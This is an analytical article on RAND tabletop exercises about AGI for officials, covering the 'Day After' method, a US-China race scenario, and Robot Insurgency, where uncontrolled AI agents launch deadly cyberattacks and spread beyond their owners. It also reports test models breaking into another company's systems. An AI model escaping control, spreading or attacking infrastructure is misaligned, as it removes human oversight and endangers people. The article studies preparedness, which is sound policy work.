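# Tabletop exercises and wargames on the arrival of AGI, run by think tanks for government officials

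## What a tabletop exercise is and how AGI became a subject for one

A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion in which people play assigned roles and respond to an invented crisis. Military planners, emergency managers and company strategists have long used exercises like this to rehearse events that rarely or never happen. Since about 2020, and more often since 2025, think tanks and research groups have used the format for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly every intellectual task at least as well as a human. They bring together current and former government officials, tell them that such a system has arrived or seems close, and ask what their government should do.

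### How a session runs

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's handbook for planners (CISA, 2021) defines a tabletop exercise as a facilitated discussion of a scripted scenario in an informal, stress-free environment. The organisers write the events in advance, often in a situation manual, which contains the scenario, background information and suggested discussion questions, according to a CISA fact sheet (2021). The session then moves through modules, or turns. Secure Community Network's *What to Expect Guide* (2024) says that each module opens with an update on events, then the players discuss in groups how to respond, and a spokesperson for each group reports what it would do.

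The facilitator presents the updates and steers the discussion. Observers watch and may comment at the end. CISA (2020) tells evaluators to keep an accurate record of what players discuss and decide, and suggests a separate recorder so that the facilitator can attend to the conversation. The organisers use these notes to write an after-action report, which describes the discussion and what should follow from it.

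RAND, a nonprofit US research organisation, runs its AGI exercises on this pattern. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes two-hour sessions in which ten to 16 people take part without preparation. In many sessions they play the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group of the National Security Council that prepares recommendations for the President, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. A subject-matter expert briefs them on the crisis and takes questions, and they discuss objectives, options and consequences. In the second turn the situation changes, usually for the worse. Players speak for the interests of their assigned office but do not have to imitate anyone who has held it.

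Notetakers in these sessions record what players ask for and what the discussion implies they would need. RAND analysts then compare the notes from several runs and identify common themes. The after-action report may therefore list a capability that no player requested by name.

Many writers call all of this wargaming, and RAND's staff have themselves referred to their AGI exercises as games. Edward Parson, a Harvard policy scholar who designed simulations of climate negotiations, listed the stricter conditions people commonly require of a game: rules that guide the players' choices, teams that decide separately without knowing one another's plans, and outcomes that follow from all those decisions together. His *How Should We Study Global Environmental Problems?* (1996) treats games as one branch of a wider family. A control team often works out the consequences. In such a wargame, a blockade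 ordered in one round changes what everybody faces in the next. RAND's designers write both turns of the scenario in advance, so players get the same second briefing whatever they chose in the first turn. This makes groups easier to compare, but it also means the session cannot show whether a decision would have worked.

Players in a tabletop exercise act within a scenario set by the designers, whereas participants in a scenario workshop write or criticise the scenario themselves. A tabletop exercise also differs from a forecast, which is a claim about how likely an event is or when it will happen. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University that studies wargames, says that wargames "do not predict what will happen in conflict or crisis", though they can help explain why and how a given outcome came about. If a designer sets the arrival of AGI next year, that date is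 a premise of the exercise, and the players' discussion does not make it more likely.

### What "AGI" means, and why officials would care

AGI has no settled definition. Some researchers define it by breadth, as AI that could perform every intellectual task a human could, at human level or better. Others, as Smith and colleagues note, stress its ability to reach superhuman levels rapidly. In 2025, Smith and colleagues called AGI hypothetical and wrote that the world "does not fully agree on what AGI even is".

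That disagreement causes more trouble for a government than for researchers. Suppose a company tells the White House that it has built AGI. Officials who define AGI by breadth would want tests across the whole range of intellectual work, and they would not count a system that failed at part of it, however dangerous its other abilities were. Officials who define AGI as rapid ascent would care more about how fast the system was improving, and might see several weeks of testing as lost time. A response plan that takes effect "when AGI arrives" could therefore start at quite different times depending on which definition its readers used.

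Exercise designers can avoid defining AGI by telling players what a system can do and what it has done. A cabinet officer can respond to a failed power grid without first settling on a definition. RAND's scenarios span several levels of AI and AGI capability, partly because each presents a different problem. But leaving the term undefined makes it harder to combine results, because players in two exercises "on AGI" may have been discussing very different machines.

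### The Day After method

RAND's format goes back to exercises on nuclear proliferation that it ran for the US Air Force after the cold war. In *"The Day After..." Study*, Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993) gave teams scenarios in which someone had used nuclear weapons against the United States, its allies or a nonaligned country, and asked them to work out a policy response.

Two years later the Pentagon wanted help with a newer worry. In January 1995 it set up an executive board on information warfare, which covered attacks on the computer networks behind military communications, electric power, banking and air traffic. In support of the board, the office of the Assistant Secretary of Defense for command, control, communications and intelligence asked RAND to apply the method to the subject. Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996), in *Strategic Information Warfare*, list five purposes:

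- define the major features of information warfare;
- sharpen senior executives' attention to it and their grasp of what it meant for national security;
- identify issues and help direct policy;
- engage leaders in government and industry on its main implications;
- coordinate with industry on the future of related information systems.

The sponsor wanted a shared description of a problem that few senior people understood, and some progress toward agreement on it. The list did not include testing an existing plan. The sponsor also asked RAND to keep to defence and avoid American offensive capabilities, which players found hard to do.

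The exercise took about four hours and had three steps. Groups of eight to ten people, each under a chairman, acted as top advisers preparing for a meeting of the National Security Council. In Step One, "The Day of", they faced a sudden change in a developing crisis. In Step Two, "The Day After", they dealt with the aftermath of an actual attack. In Step Three, "The Day Before", they returned to the present and asked what policies, research or intelligence work could make such a crisis less likely or less damaging. In every step, the group revised a draft memo to the President on issues and options and agreed on recommendations where it could. The designers put the preventive step last so that players would write an agenda for action while the difficulties of the first two steps were still fresh.

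RAND considered four scenarios: a Chinese move against Taiwan, a Russian crime syndicate diverting nuclear material to Iran, a second Mexican revolution, and an Iranian bid for dominance in the Persian Gulf around 2000. After consulting the sponsor's staff, it chose the Gulf because senior players would find that setting the most credible, the team could reuse a structure it had tested in its proliferation work, and the threat of nuclear war would not affect every decision the way it would in the China scenario. In the finished scenario, Iran and a Saudi opposition movement attack information systems in Saudi Arabia and the United States while Washington deploys forces to the region.

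The team ran the exercise six times between January and June 1995, by the count in the report's summary, with different players and a revised text each time. The report's table of sessions lists seven dates, beginning with two among RAND's own staff, while *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996), a short brief on the same work, mentions only three runs with senior officials and industry. More than 170 people took part, and by May they included four-star officers and chief executives. As the team developed the design, it added more and stronger information attacks and reduced the conventional fighting. It admitted that it had combined the most severe candidate threats it had found in one concentrated period.

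In the great majority of groups, players saw the threat as more serious after the exercise than before it. Molander and colleagues link this change to learning, saying that players took the subject more seriously as they found out more about it. They may be right, but spending half a day in a deliberately severe scenario may also have made players more worried, and RAND's design could not separate the two effects.

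The recommendations have a similar history. RAND reported wide agreement that a single office close to the President should lead the federal response and begin by assessing the risk. RAND also proposed a study of a "minimum essential information infrastructure", the smallest set of systems, procedures and laws that would keep the country functioning under attack. The designers had written this last idea into the exercise as a possible initiative. Molander and colleagues wrote that players found it "conceptually very attractive", but the record of the June session shows that one of the seven groups thought it neither feasible nor affordable. Another group thought it necessary and wanted the Defense Department to take charge of it. The groups also disagreed about where the lead office should sit. One preferred the White House budget office, and another preferred a new body reporting to the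 Vice President.

RAND continued its work on the subject with *Strategic Information Warfare Rising* (Molander, Wilson and colleagues, 1998), which offered a framework meant to help identify which issues needed decisions, and in what forum.

### The case for gaming AGI

Thirty years after the Gulf scenario, RAND's researchers returned to the method to study AGI. They used two turns instead of three steps and included the "day before" discussion only in some runs. They justify using a game on the grounds that AGI could affect economic growth and military power on a very large scale, but nobody has observed its effects or knows which factors will matter most. Smith and colleagues argue that gaming is useful for exploring how the parts of a policy problem relate when those relationships are unknown, citing Parson's 1996 chapter "What Can You Learn from a Game?"

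Parson's endorsement in that chapter was narrower than the citation might suggest. According to a summary of *Parson* (2007) on the blog A Horse of Peas, he assessed four uses of simulation games. He thought them unsuitable for most experiments, because nobody can repeat a complex game under controlled conditions. He doubted that they could teach decision makers the essentials of a problem, since the designers would need to understand those essentials better than the players do. He saw promise in using them to combine technical knowledge with political and economic knowledge, though few people had tried. He thought most of their value to date lay in prompting creativity and fresh insight, and that this required a sober debriefing afterwards.

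His companion paper of the same year, on climate change, explains why a game might work where other methods work poorly. A formal model needs its questions specified before anyone builds it, which is a problem when nobody yet knows what to ask. An expert panel that reports to governments tends to keep to the existing agenda, and its members hesitate to speculate about what a particular state or company would do, because somebody in the room may take offence. Players in assigned roles have to speculate, and they also bring knowledge that no designer would have thought to request. Parson repeats a story from the economist Thomas Schelling about an exercise on a Soviet invasion of northern Iran, in which a military planner realised that Tehran held ten times as much usable jet fuel as planners had believed, because households there cooked with kerosene.

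The high stakes and poorly understood causes plainly carry over to AGI. But Parson cautioned that high stakes alone do little to justify a game, since the same argument "would equally support consulting oracles and fortune-tellers". He also thought that games work best on problems of intermediate novelty, where people understand some of the pieces but lack a way to put them together, and that the insights are likely to be only as good as the players. No player has experience of AGI, but a former deputy secretary knows how the US government behaves in an emergency, including who has the authority to act, how long attribution takes and which agencies will not share information. The exercises are more reliable when they draw on that knowledge than when players guess how the AI will behave.

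RAND's researchers think the US government will probably develop its AGI policy mainly by responding to crises, rather than in advance. If they are right, officials can still use exercises to find out which judgments they would struggle to make, which capabilities they would lack, and which playbooks (response plans written before a crisis) are missing. Framing AGI as a crisis also avoids a problem Parson found with climate change, where consequences take decades to appear and players lose their sense of realism between turns. RAND sets its AGI scenarios 12 to 18 months ahead and tells players to assume that the world is otherwise much as they know it.

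That convenience has a drawback, which is why the first question about any exercise on AGI is what timeline it assumes, both for the technology's arrival and for how fast it improves afterwards. A group with eighteen months to prepare will want different things than a group with ten years. The second question is which conclusions came from the players and which from the designers, a distinction that was already hard to make in 1995. The last is what officials did with the result. A Pentagon office had asked for the Gulf exercise, and a board needed a strategy. RAND began its AGI series on its own initiative, paid for it with operating income and philanthropic gifts, and had to find its own audience in government.

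## RAND's Two Moonshots exercise: China races for AGI and a US company claims to have it

RAND kept its AGI exercises short so that it could run them many times with different kinds of people. It organises them through Infinite Potential, a programme in its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI. In the standard two-hour session, players discuss courses of action that their fictional staffs present. At the end of the second turn, the facilitator asks them to reassess their first response. In some sessions, players answer from their own experience instead of playing cabinet roles.

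Smith and colleagues wanted a wide range of players because AGI could have many different effects. A Treasury official might raise a problem with the banks that a weapons specialist wouldn't think of. Each turn lasts only about an hour, including the briefing and questions, which is long enough to find out what a group disagrees about but rarely long enough to work out a detailed plan.

By October 2025, Rich Girven of RAND had counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year. They totaled more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to 13 or 14 players per session. RAND's web page *"Day After" AGI Games* put the total at "hundreds" in 2026. RAND's later reports on economic and societal impacts and on loss of control (AI systems acting outside human direction when people cannot readily stop them) each draw on 26 games. Its European report draws on 17 and its Societal Warfare report on seven.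 The four reports cover at most 76 games, and probably fewer, because some scenarios appear in more than one report.

Girven says the aim is preparedness rather than prediction. He expects the sessions to show where experts agree, where they differ, and how the quality of their decisions changes as AI develops faster. Notes from many runs can help identify agreement and disagreement, but they are much less useful for assessing the quality of decisions, because the fixed second turn doesn't show which decisions were good.

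### The argument for contingency plans

RAND built the platform because it expects crises to drive AGI policy. Smith and colleagues support this view by citing *Riding the Coming Wave* (2025), in which RAND researcher Joel Predd argued for AGI contingency plans. Although the government cannot choose the crisis, it can decide beforehand who would assess one, what tools they would need and which options they would consider.

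Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, support this view with three precedents. The attacks of September 11 reversed George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad. The Arab uprisings drew Barack Obama back into the Middle East while he was trying to leave it. Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended the Biden administration's hope of stable relations with Moscow that would let it concentrate on China. In each case, they argue, policymakers could see many of the underlying forces but had to improvise because they hadn't planned for the hardest form those forces might take. They expect leaders to face something similar with AI this decade, perhaps within the current presidential term. They also think people who doubt that AI will progress quickly should follow this advice, since planning for an outcome doesn't require predicting it.

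The precedents are good evidence that events can overturn an administration's priorities, but weaker evidence that better plans would have helped. Leaders were unprepared in all three cases, so the cases cannot show how much better a prepared government would have done. A plan for one kind of crisis also may not suit the one that occurs.

Predd's argument still leaves officials with much to do early. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* page reports a common finding across the centre's research, that governments must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it comes. A written plan costs little, but a team that can test the most advanced AI systems needs money, specialist staff and access to the companies' models, and a government that waits for a crisis will not have these in place. The contingency approach is therefore easiest to follow for no-regret actions, which are worth taking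 whichever view of the future proves right.

### The two turns

Two Moonshots was the first scenario on which RAND published an after-action report. In *Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), the organisers summarise six runs. At the usual ten to 16 players a session, that would be 60 to 96 people.

In the first turn, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a moonshot, a national programme to reach AGI within 12 months. This is the after-action report's version, whereas Girven's summary for a general audience says China announced the programme. The difference matters to players because a public announcement might be propaganda or an attempt to frighten Washington, while a secret decision is more likely to reflect what Chinese leaders intend, provided the intelligence is right.

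The premise had some basis in the politics of the time. In its *AGI Memo* (2025), the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, counted at least two Chinese national programmes that openly aimed to achieve AGI, and no explicitly named American one. It suggested that the most ambitious American effort might be a $2 billion programme announced more than six years earlier, a hundredth of the sum in RAND's scenario. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) quotes a 2024 report in which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged the United States to set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In RAND's scenario, China had already launched such a programme.

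In the second turn, a leading American AI company asks for direct government support after its system crosses a performance threshold that the company claims represents AGI. Players, who spent the first turn on the danger of falling behind, now have to consider that an American firm might already be ahead, and what the government owes it or should demand from it. Support could take many forms. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* treats government control of AI development as a range and focuses on the extreme end, where Washington brings the work into a single project.

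As RAND describes them, neither event involves an accident or an AI system that escapes control. The scenario is about competition, so players who worried mainly about safety must have already had that concern. This makes their presence in the results more interesting, but the exercise probably gave more encouragement to players who thought in terms of a race.

### Whether to believe the technical claims

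In both turns, the players needed to judge technical claims before they could recommend much. China's claim was implied by its 12-month deadline for AGI. A government that sets such a deadline may have scientists who know how to build AGI, but it may also have listened to an over-optimistic adviser or set an impossible target to make its officials hurry. Intelligence could confirm the decision and the budget without showing which explanation was true.

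The American claim was explicit, but the company wanted something from the government and so had a reason to exaggerate. It claimed both that its system had crossed the performance threshold and that this made the system AGI. Outside testers could check the first claim. The second depends on the definition of AGI, and Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, call the threshold to AGI "unknown, potentially unknowable". A government testing team could tell the President what the system can do and how reliably it does it, but might never be able to confirm that it is AGI.

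Players also debated which bottlenecks were slowing AI companies down, which bears on both claims. If companies mainly lack money and electricity, $200 billion could bring AGI closer, and the United States could respond by providing more of both. If they need a new idea, a larger budget would help less and the Chinese deadline would look doubtful. Predd and colleagues report that players often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and saw opportunities to give the laboratories proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. Those recommendations make most sense if money, power and data are the main constraints, so players who made them had already taken a position on a technical question that the group could not settle.

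### Whether being first would give a lasting advantage

Even a true claim might not call for a drastic response. Coming second would be unwelcome but perhaps tolerable if a second country could build AGI a few months after the first, but it might be a disaster if the first country could use its lead to stay ahead permanently. Players debated exactly how US security would suffer if China built AGI before an American firm did. They wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI gives its first owner a durable advantage, and what long-term advantages its use might bring.

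There are serious arguments on each side. Jim Mitre of RAND told the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2025 that AGI "might enable a significant first-mover advantage" through the sudden appearance of a decisive "wonder weapon" (The Washington Times, 2025). He said only that this was possible, but a cautious official might think that enough to act on. Self-improvement could also create a lasting lead. If an AI system can do much of the work of building its successor, the country that has it first may also develop the next one sooner, and its lead could grow.

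Such a lead might not last, partly because the model could be stolen. A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone who copies them has most of what the developer paid for. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to protect their weights from a determined state without government help. If so, how long the American company kept its lead in the second turn would depend partly on how Washington answered its request, since help with security could preserve the lead where money alone would not.

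David Frelinger and Karl Mueller, also of RAND, object to treating the competition as a race that one side wins outright. Their paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), argues that the United States should put avoiding strategic disaster first, whatever course AI development takes. Frelinger gave part of their reasoning on a RAND podcast, *AGI Rideout* (2026), where he said that countries may act unpredictably and misunderstand one another because so much rests on expectations about the future. A government that expects its rival to gain permanent dominance has a motive to stop it, even if the expectation is wrong.

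The players reasoned in the way that worries Frelinger and Mueller. Their judgments about first-mover advantage affected how seriously they took options that might help American AI development but damage strategic or crisis stability. Stability here means that neither China nor the United States sees much to gain from attacking, even when tension is high. RAND has since examined the extreme case, in which a competitor attacks to slow its rival, in a separate game called Breakwater. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes the game, which is meant to find out when a competitor might use cyberattacks or military force this way and how beliefs about AI timelines change its tolerance for risk.

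### How much time was left, and what to do with it

The players' recommendations also depended on how much time they thought the government had. Predd and colleagues trace that judgment to how each player defined AGI.

A player who defines AGI by the breadth of its abilities can expect its effects to spread over months or years as firms and agencies adopt it, which leaves time to consult the departments and negotiate terms with the company. But one who defines it as a rapid rise in capability may think the government has only weeks before the system becomes far more powerful than the company described.

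Players who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual process. Normally, agency staff draft options, deputies narrow them down, and the principals discuss what remains. Skipping those steps saves time, but it also removes many of the people who might notice that a claim is wrong, and the crisis in this exercise consists largely of unchecked claims.

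Whether players favored racing depended on which danger they thought was worse, not just on how short the deadline was. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended countering Chinese progress or accelerating American progress. Those who stressed safety risks recommended actions that could give up some of the American advantage in order to reach an entente, or understanding, with China for the sake of longer-term human security. A short deadline makes diplomacy as urgent for the second group as racing is for the first.

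A definition of AGI that leaves only weeks to act probably favours racing over an entente, even among people who would choose an agreement if they thought there was time to negotiate one. Washington can subsidise a company or waive a regulation on its own authority, but an entente needs Chinese agreement and probably some way for each government to check that the other is complying.

An understanding with China is plausible. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) points to the November 2024 agreement between the two countries' leaders that humans, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. RAND's researchers call the agreement modest but think it could be a foundation for discussing mutual restraint. They argue that neither country alone can manage the misuse of AGI, for instance by a rogue group developing weapons of mass destruction. But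 the nuclear agreement did not require either side to slow its AI research. The players who favoured an entente were willing to give up part of the American lead, which is much harder for a President to offer, particularly just after a US company has claimed to have AGI.

Predd and colleagues write, plausibly, that these judgments motivated the players' choices, but the players voiced their beliefs and recommendations in the same conversation, so the influence could have run the other way. Someone who arrived in favour of racing China could easily find reasons to think that a first-mover advantage would last, or choose the definition of AGI that made speed seem necessary. RAND could test this by briefing some groups on a system that improves gradually and others on one that improves within weeks, then comparing what they recommend.

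The result is awkward for RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, whose web page describes an effort to establish common ground that "moves beyond definitional disagreements" and considers real-world implications. Describing what a system can do, without calling it AGI, often achieves this. It could not fully do so in Two Moonshots, because the Chinese programme and the American company both used the term to describe what they claimed they would build or had built. As long as officials hear the word from other people, each of them will give it a meaning and infer a deadline from that meaning.

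### What the players asked for

Players focused on the government's ability to understand frontier AI (the most advanced systems in development) in the United States and abroad. Girven lists credible technical verification, rapid analysis of AI threats and the ability to act at short notice among the common themes of the six runs. In the first turn, this would require analysts who can judge whether a Chinese deadline is realistic, and in the second, people who can examine an American company's system and report on it independently.

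They also wanted a framework for engagement between the government and the companies, which could create opportunities to collaborate as the technology becomes more powerful. The second turn shows why a government would want one before a crisis. Officials need the company's cooperation to test its system, and the company needs money, data or protection from them. Without agreed terms, they would have to bargain over access, secrecy and control while some people in the room believed that every week counted. A framework could make support conditional on testing, so the government would not end up backing a claim it had been unable to check.

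The measures to help American laboratories also have problems. Large power plants and transmission lines usually take years to build, so looser energy rules would help less with a 12-month deadline than in a longer contest, unless companies used them to install generators on their own sites. The government could share data faster, but giving a company classified data creates a security problem. If China can steal the company's model, it may also obtain some of what the model learned from that data.

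RAND heard similar requests in later exercises with quite different plots. In its report on economic and societal impacts, it recommends that the government build the capacity to evaluate frontier systems independently instead of relying on the laboratories' own reports, and that it write playbooks for dealing with dominant AI firms. In its Societal Warfare report, about a Chinese campaign to exploit domestic anger over AI, it again recommends that the government get more visibility into frontier development. The repetition is encouraging, but RAND ran all of these games and its analysts looked for missing capabilities and playbooks each time. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, separately reached a related conclusion. It called for a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the key performance thresholds of frontier systems, and for diplomatic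 channels with China that cover AGI (CNAS, 2026).

Independent verification is the best candidate for a no-regret action, because it is useful to players who disagreed about almost everything else. Officials who want to race need to know whether the company's system works before spending public money on it, and those who want an entente need to know what the system can do before offering China any limits on it. Subsidies and looser energy rules mainly help officials who want to race, and those who want an entente might think these measures make the problem worse.

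## RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise: a cyberattack traced to uncontrolled AI agents

In Robot Insurgency, people die and an AI system escapes its owners' control, neither of which happens in Two Moonshots, another scenario in the same RAND series. RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, in the usual two-hour format with players acting as the Principals Committee. Smith and colleagues published the after-action report that October.

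### What happens in the scenario

In the first turn, a cyberattack has struck driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems for water and power across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles. A fictional intelligence assessment describes similar attacks around the world, but the government cannot tell who is behind them. Players must decide how to respond and how to prevent another attack. The government is already considering shutting down digital systems and taking military action against any state that seems to be involved.

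The second turn is set a week later. Investigators have confirmed that AI agents, programs that can carry out long tasks on their own, launched the attack and that nobody controls them. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to act in the physical world, for instance by taking over factories. Their goals are unknown, and they do not communicate.

Smith and colleagues explain that the scenario deliberately combines a massive cyberattack that uses AI with a loss of control over AI. A rogue AGI would act through computer networks, at least at first, so some of the same preparations might help against both. They emphasised loss of control because they thought the possible harm was large enough to justify the attention, though they acknowledged that nobody knows what form it would take.

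Two members of the team, Michael Vermeer and Gregory Smith, also helped write *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), which describes a larger attack of the same kind. In this "robotics insurgency", a hostile state or an AGI with harmful goals turns ordinary machines into weapons. In the paper's example, robots, drones and driverless vehicles carry explosives to the oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while other vehicles block the highways and locomotives block the railways. About a million people live or work in the area, and the attack would disrupt a third of the country's container shipping capacity.

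The paper discusses a danger that grows as capable robots spread, and it notes that experts disagree about when AGI will arrive. The exercise, however, is set in late 2025 or early 2026, sooner than RAND's usual 12 to 18 months ahead.

### Who played

The after-action report breaks down the players in each run by background. Its figures add up to 50 people, 17 of them current or former officials.

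| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principals, current or former | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Government staff, current or former | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Eleven of the 17 officials played in the fourth run, which had no analysts. The third run had one official among 12 players, and nine of the others were junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere. When Smith and colleagues report that something came up in all four exercises, they mean one group of officials and three groups made up mostly of researchers.

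The text of the report describes two groups that included current or former senior principals playing roles they knew from experience, but the table shows principals in three groups. The single principal in the first run may have played an unfamiliar role, which would explain the difference, but Smith and colleagues do not say so.

RAND invited people from the Departments of War (formerly Defense), State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies. The former officials included deputy secretaries and other political appointees from several administrations. There were only 17 officials, so most departments can have had only a few people there. RAND deliberately mixed specialists in AI policy with officials who were just interested in it, as a real crisis probably would.

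The team also made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs. If the table lists the runs in order, the officials in the fourth group played the most heavily revised version. Differences between them and the earlier groups could come from their experience or the revisions.

### Why attribution governed the response

Attribution means working out who carried out an attack. Every group discussed it in the first turn, and players wanted to do very different things depending on the answer:

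- If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war that called for an assertive response, designed to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists had attacked, they thought the United States might need a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
- If a rogue AI agent had attacked, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading.

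A President could not mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time. Warships heading for the Taiwan Strait would give Beijing good reason to expect an American attack, and Chinese officials would then be unlikely to share details of their own networks. But if Washington held its forces back and asked for help, and China turned out to be the attacker, the delay would have given China time to prepare its next move.

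Smith and colleagues describe the responses as mutually incompatible. By their own account, though, the main conflict is between the response to China and the other two, since players wanted Chinese help against both terrorists and a rogue AI. The most urgent question was therefore whether China was behind the attack. Confidently ruling China out would have settled much of the argument about what to do abroad, even if no one could identify the attacker.

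Knowing that AI agents had carried out the attack would not be enough for players, who also wanted to know where the agents came from, who owned them, and whether the attack was intentional. For example, if a Chinese laboratory had lost control of the agents, its staff would be among the most useful people to talk to, but if the Chinese government had released the agents on purpose, they would be weapons. Investigators might be unable to tell these cases apart from the code, which could be identical in both.

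Every group also worried about further attacks. Players said that uncertainty about what might come next would push them towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive steps that were themselves disruptive. This makes the attribution problem worse, because fear of another attack made players want to act before they knew who was responsible, even though not knowing is a good reason to wait.

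Uncertainty about the attacker's identity was a prominent subject largely because RAND's designers withheld that information and made the response to the uncertainty one of the first turn's decisions, so every group had to discuss it. The players' account of which responses rule each other out is more informative and draws on their knowledge of diplomacy and military planning.

Attribution was also a problem in RAND's later Societal Warfare games. Smith and colleagues report that players struggled to decide in time who was responsible and how to respond, because protest, foreign influence, cyber intrusion and physical attack were hard to tell apart.

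### Actions that did not depend on the attacker

Players looked for steps they could take whoever was responsible, and identified three:

- strengthening cyber defences around critical infrastructure and military assets, especially command and communications;
- isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised;
- planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and driverless vehicles.

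They called these no-regret responses. The label is fair in that the actions make sense whoever the attacker is, but some could do more harm than others. Stronger defences are useful in almost any future. Isolating a large data centre could cut off hospitals, banks and businesses that depend on it, and officials might well regret that if the data centre turned out to be clean. The players seem to have been aware of this problem, since they expected their emergency measures to have serious social and economic side effects and asked for estimates, which nobody could give them.

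Vermeer and colleagues found few if any comprehensive no-regret options for restricting what civilian robots can do. A highly mobile robot with dexterous hands and its own computing power is more dangerous if someone hijacks it but also more useful, and a country that banned such machines could lose the industry to others. The researchers would rather have manufacturers design robots for safety from the start, favour specialised machines over general ones and meet required levels of security. They would ban only combinations of abilities that pose excessive risks. Most of this has to happen before the robots are sold, whereas the players were dealing with robots already on the streets.

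### Shutting machines down

All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could do it on a large scale. Nobody in the room knew which systems were most at risk. Players therefore asked for ways to switch off only the riskiest ones, since turning everything off could do more harm than the attack.

The players did not think the government had what it would need for a targeted shutdown. Officials would have to know which machines are in use in the United States and be able to reach the companies that make and operate them at short notice. Vermeer and colleagues note that many of the leading makers of humanoid robots are Chinese, so in the version of events where China is the suspect, Washington might have to ask Chinese firms to turn their products off.

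The off switch is also difficult to design. A machine under an attacker's control may ignore a command sent over the network, so some players thought that switches would have to be physically built into the machines. Two groups also discussed what the government could have done beforehand, and their players raised concerns about security and civil rights. A switch that lets the government disable every car of a certain model would be very attractive to hackers, and it would give officials a new power over the cars' owners.

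The bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act would require AI companies to create a single access point for shutting down their AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI bot’s rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers* (2026). Members of Congress introduced it after OpenAI's test models broke into another company's systems in July 2026. Such a switch might stop a model that still runs on its developer's computers, but it would not solve the problem in the second turn of Robot Insurgency, where the agents have already spread far beyond any one company's computers.

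Players also wanted to know which infrastructure to disconnect before the attack reached it. Lacking a better list, they used the Department of Homeland Security's critical infrastructure sectors, but those categories are too broad to identify which pumping station or substation an official should take offline first.

### Surviving and fighting back

By the second turn, all four groups thought the agents had probably compromised critical infrastructure so badly that it might be hard to recover. They wanted backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care.

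Every group also recommended responses that required large-scale coordination with companies, other governments and civil society. Only one group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so officials might be unable to trust phone calls or emails. That group asked for secure communications to be set up in advance. Smith and colleagues write in their summary that many participants wanted secure communications, but in their detailed account they attribute the warning to a single exercise. If the warning is right, the other three groups might have been unable to carry out their plans.

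Players wanted the government to be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, and if possible to capture copies of it for study. They disagreed, or were unsure, about who should do this work. Some favoured a government team, while others preferred an arrangement with AI companies, which employ most of the experts and may have more advanced tools. In either case the government would need help from the owners of the affected networks, because it cannot see most of what an agent does there.

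Analysts would also have to explain what the agent was trying to do. Players felt they needed to understand its motives, or what the report calls its psychology, before they could communicate with it. They had less information about this than about any other part of the exercise, because no player had encountered such an agent and the designers had given it no known motives.

All four groups nevertheless wanted to attack it. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to disabling electronic equipment over a wide area with electromagnetic pulse weapons. A pulse strong enough to destroy the agent's computers would also destroy any unprotected computers, radios and backup systems nearby, and copies of the agent elsewhere would survive. Vermeer told Vox that people considering scenarios like this "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities".

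Some players suggested rules of engagement setting out when and how the government may use force against such a threat. In every group, at least some players also argued that defending against AI would require AI, and asked for a plan to keep research and development going during an attack. This conflicts with the wish to isolate data centres, because the same buildings may hold both the agents and the computing power that defenders need. A shutdown plan would have to specify which data centres stay on.

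Many players thought it might be almost impossible to respond effectively to rogue agents that had spread so far. They may be right, but the designers chose how far the agents had spread, and players might have been much more confident if the agents had reached only a few data centres. The finding supports the case for acting before agents spread, but it provides little evidence about how likely such a spread is.

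### What to ask of China and of the public

In the second turn, all four groups considered international cooperation vital, including with China. They wanted diplomatic plans made in advance, because a government can't easily set up new channels in a few days. They also thought a back channel to Beijing on rogue AI would help. If both sides had already discussed the subject privately, a call about an escaped agent would be less likely to sound like a trick.

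RAND researchers had made a similar case in their August 2025 paper on cooperation with China, which also covers crises triggered by autonomous agents. They do not expect cooperation to develop without deliberate diplomacy.

The players were also strongly worried that China or another state might take advantage of the crisis, and they wanted flexible ways to deter it while the United States was busy with the attack. Deterrence usually involves a visible threat, and moving forces into position to discourage China would mean doing much of what players thought would make cooperation impossible. A back channel might at least let American officials explain what the forces were for.

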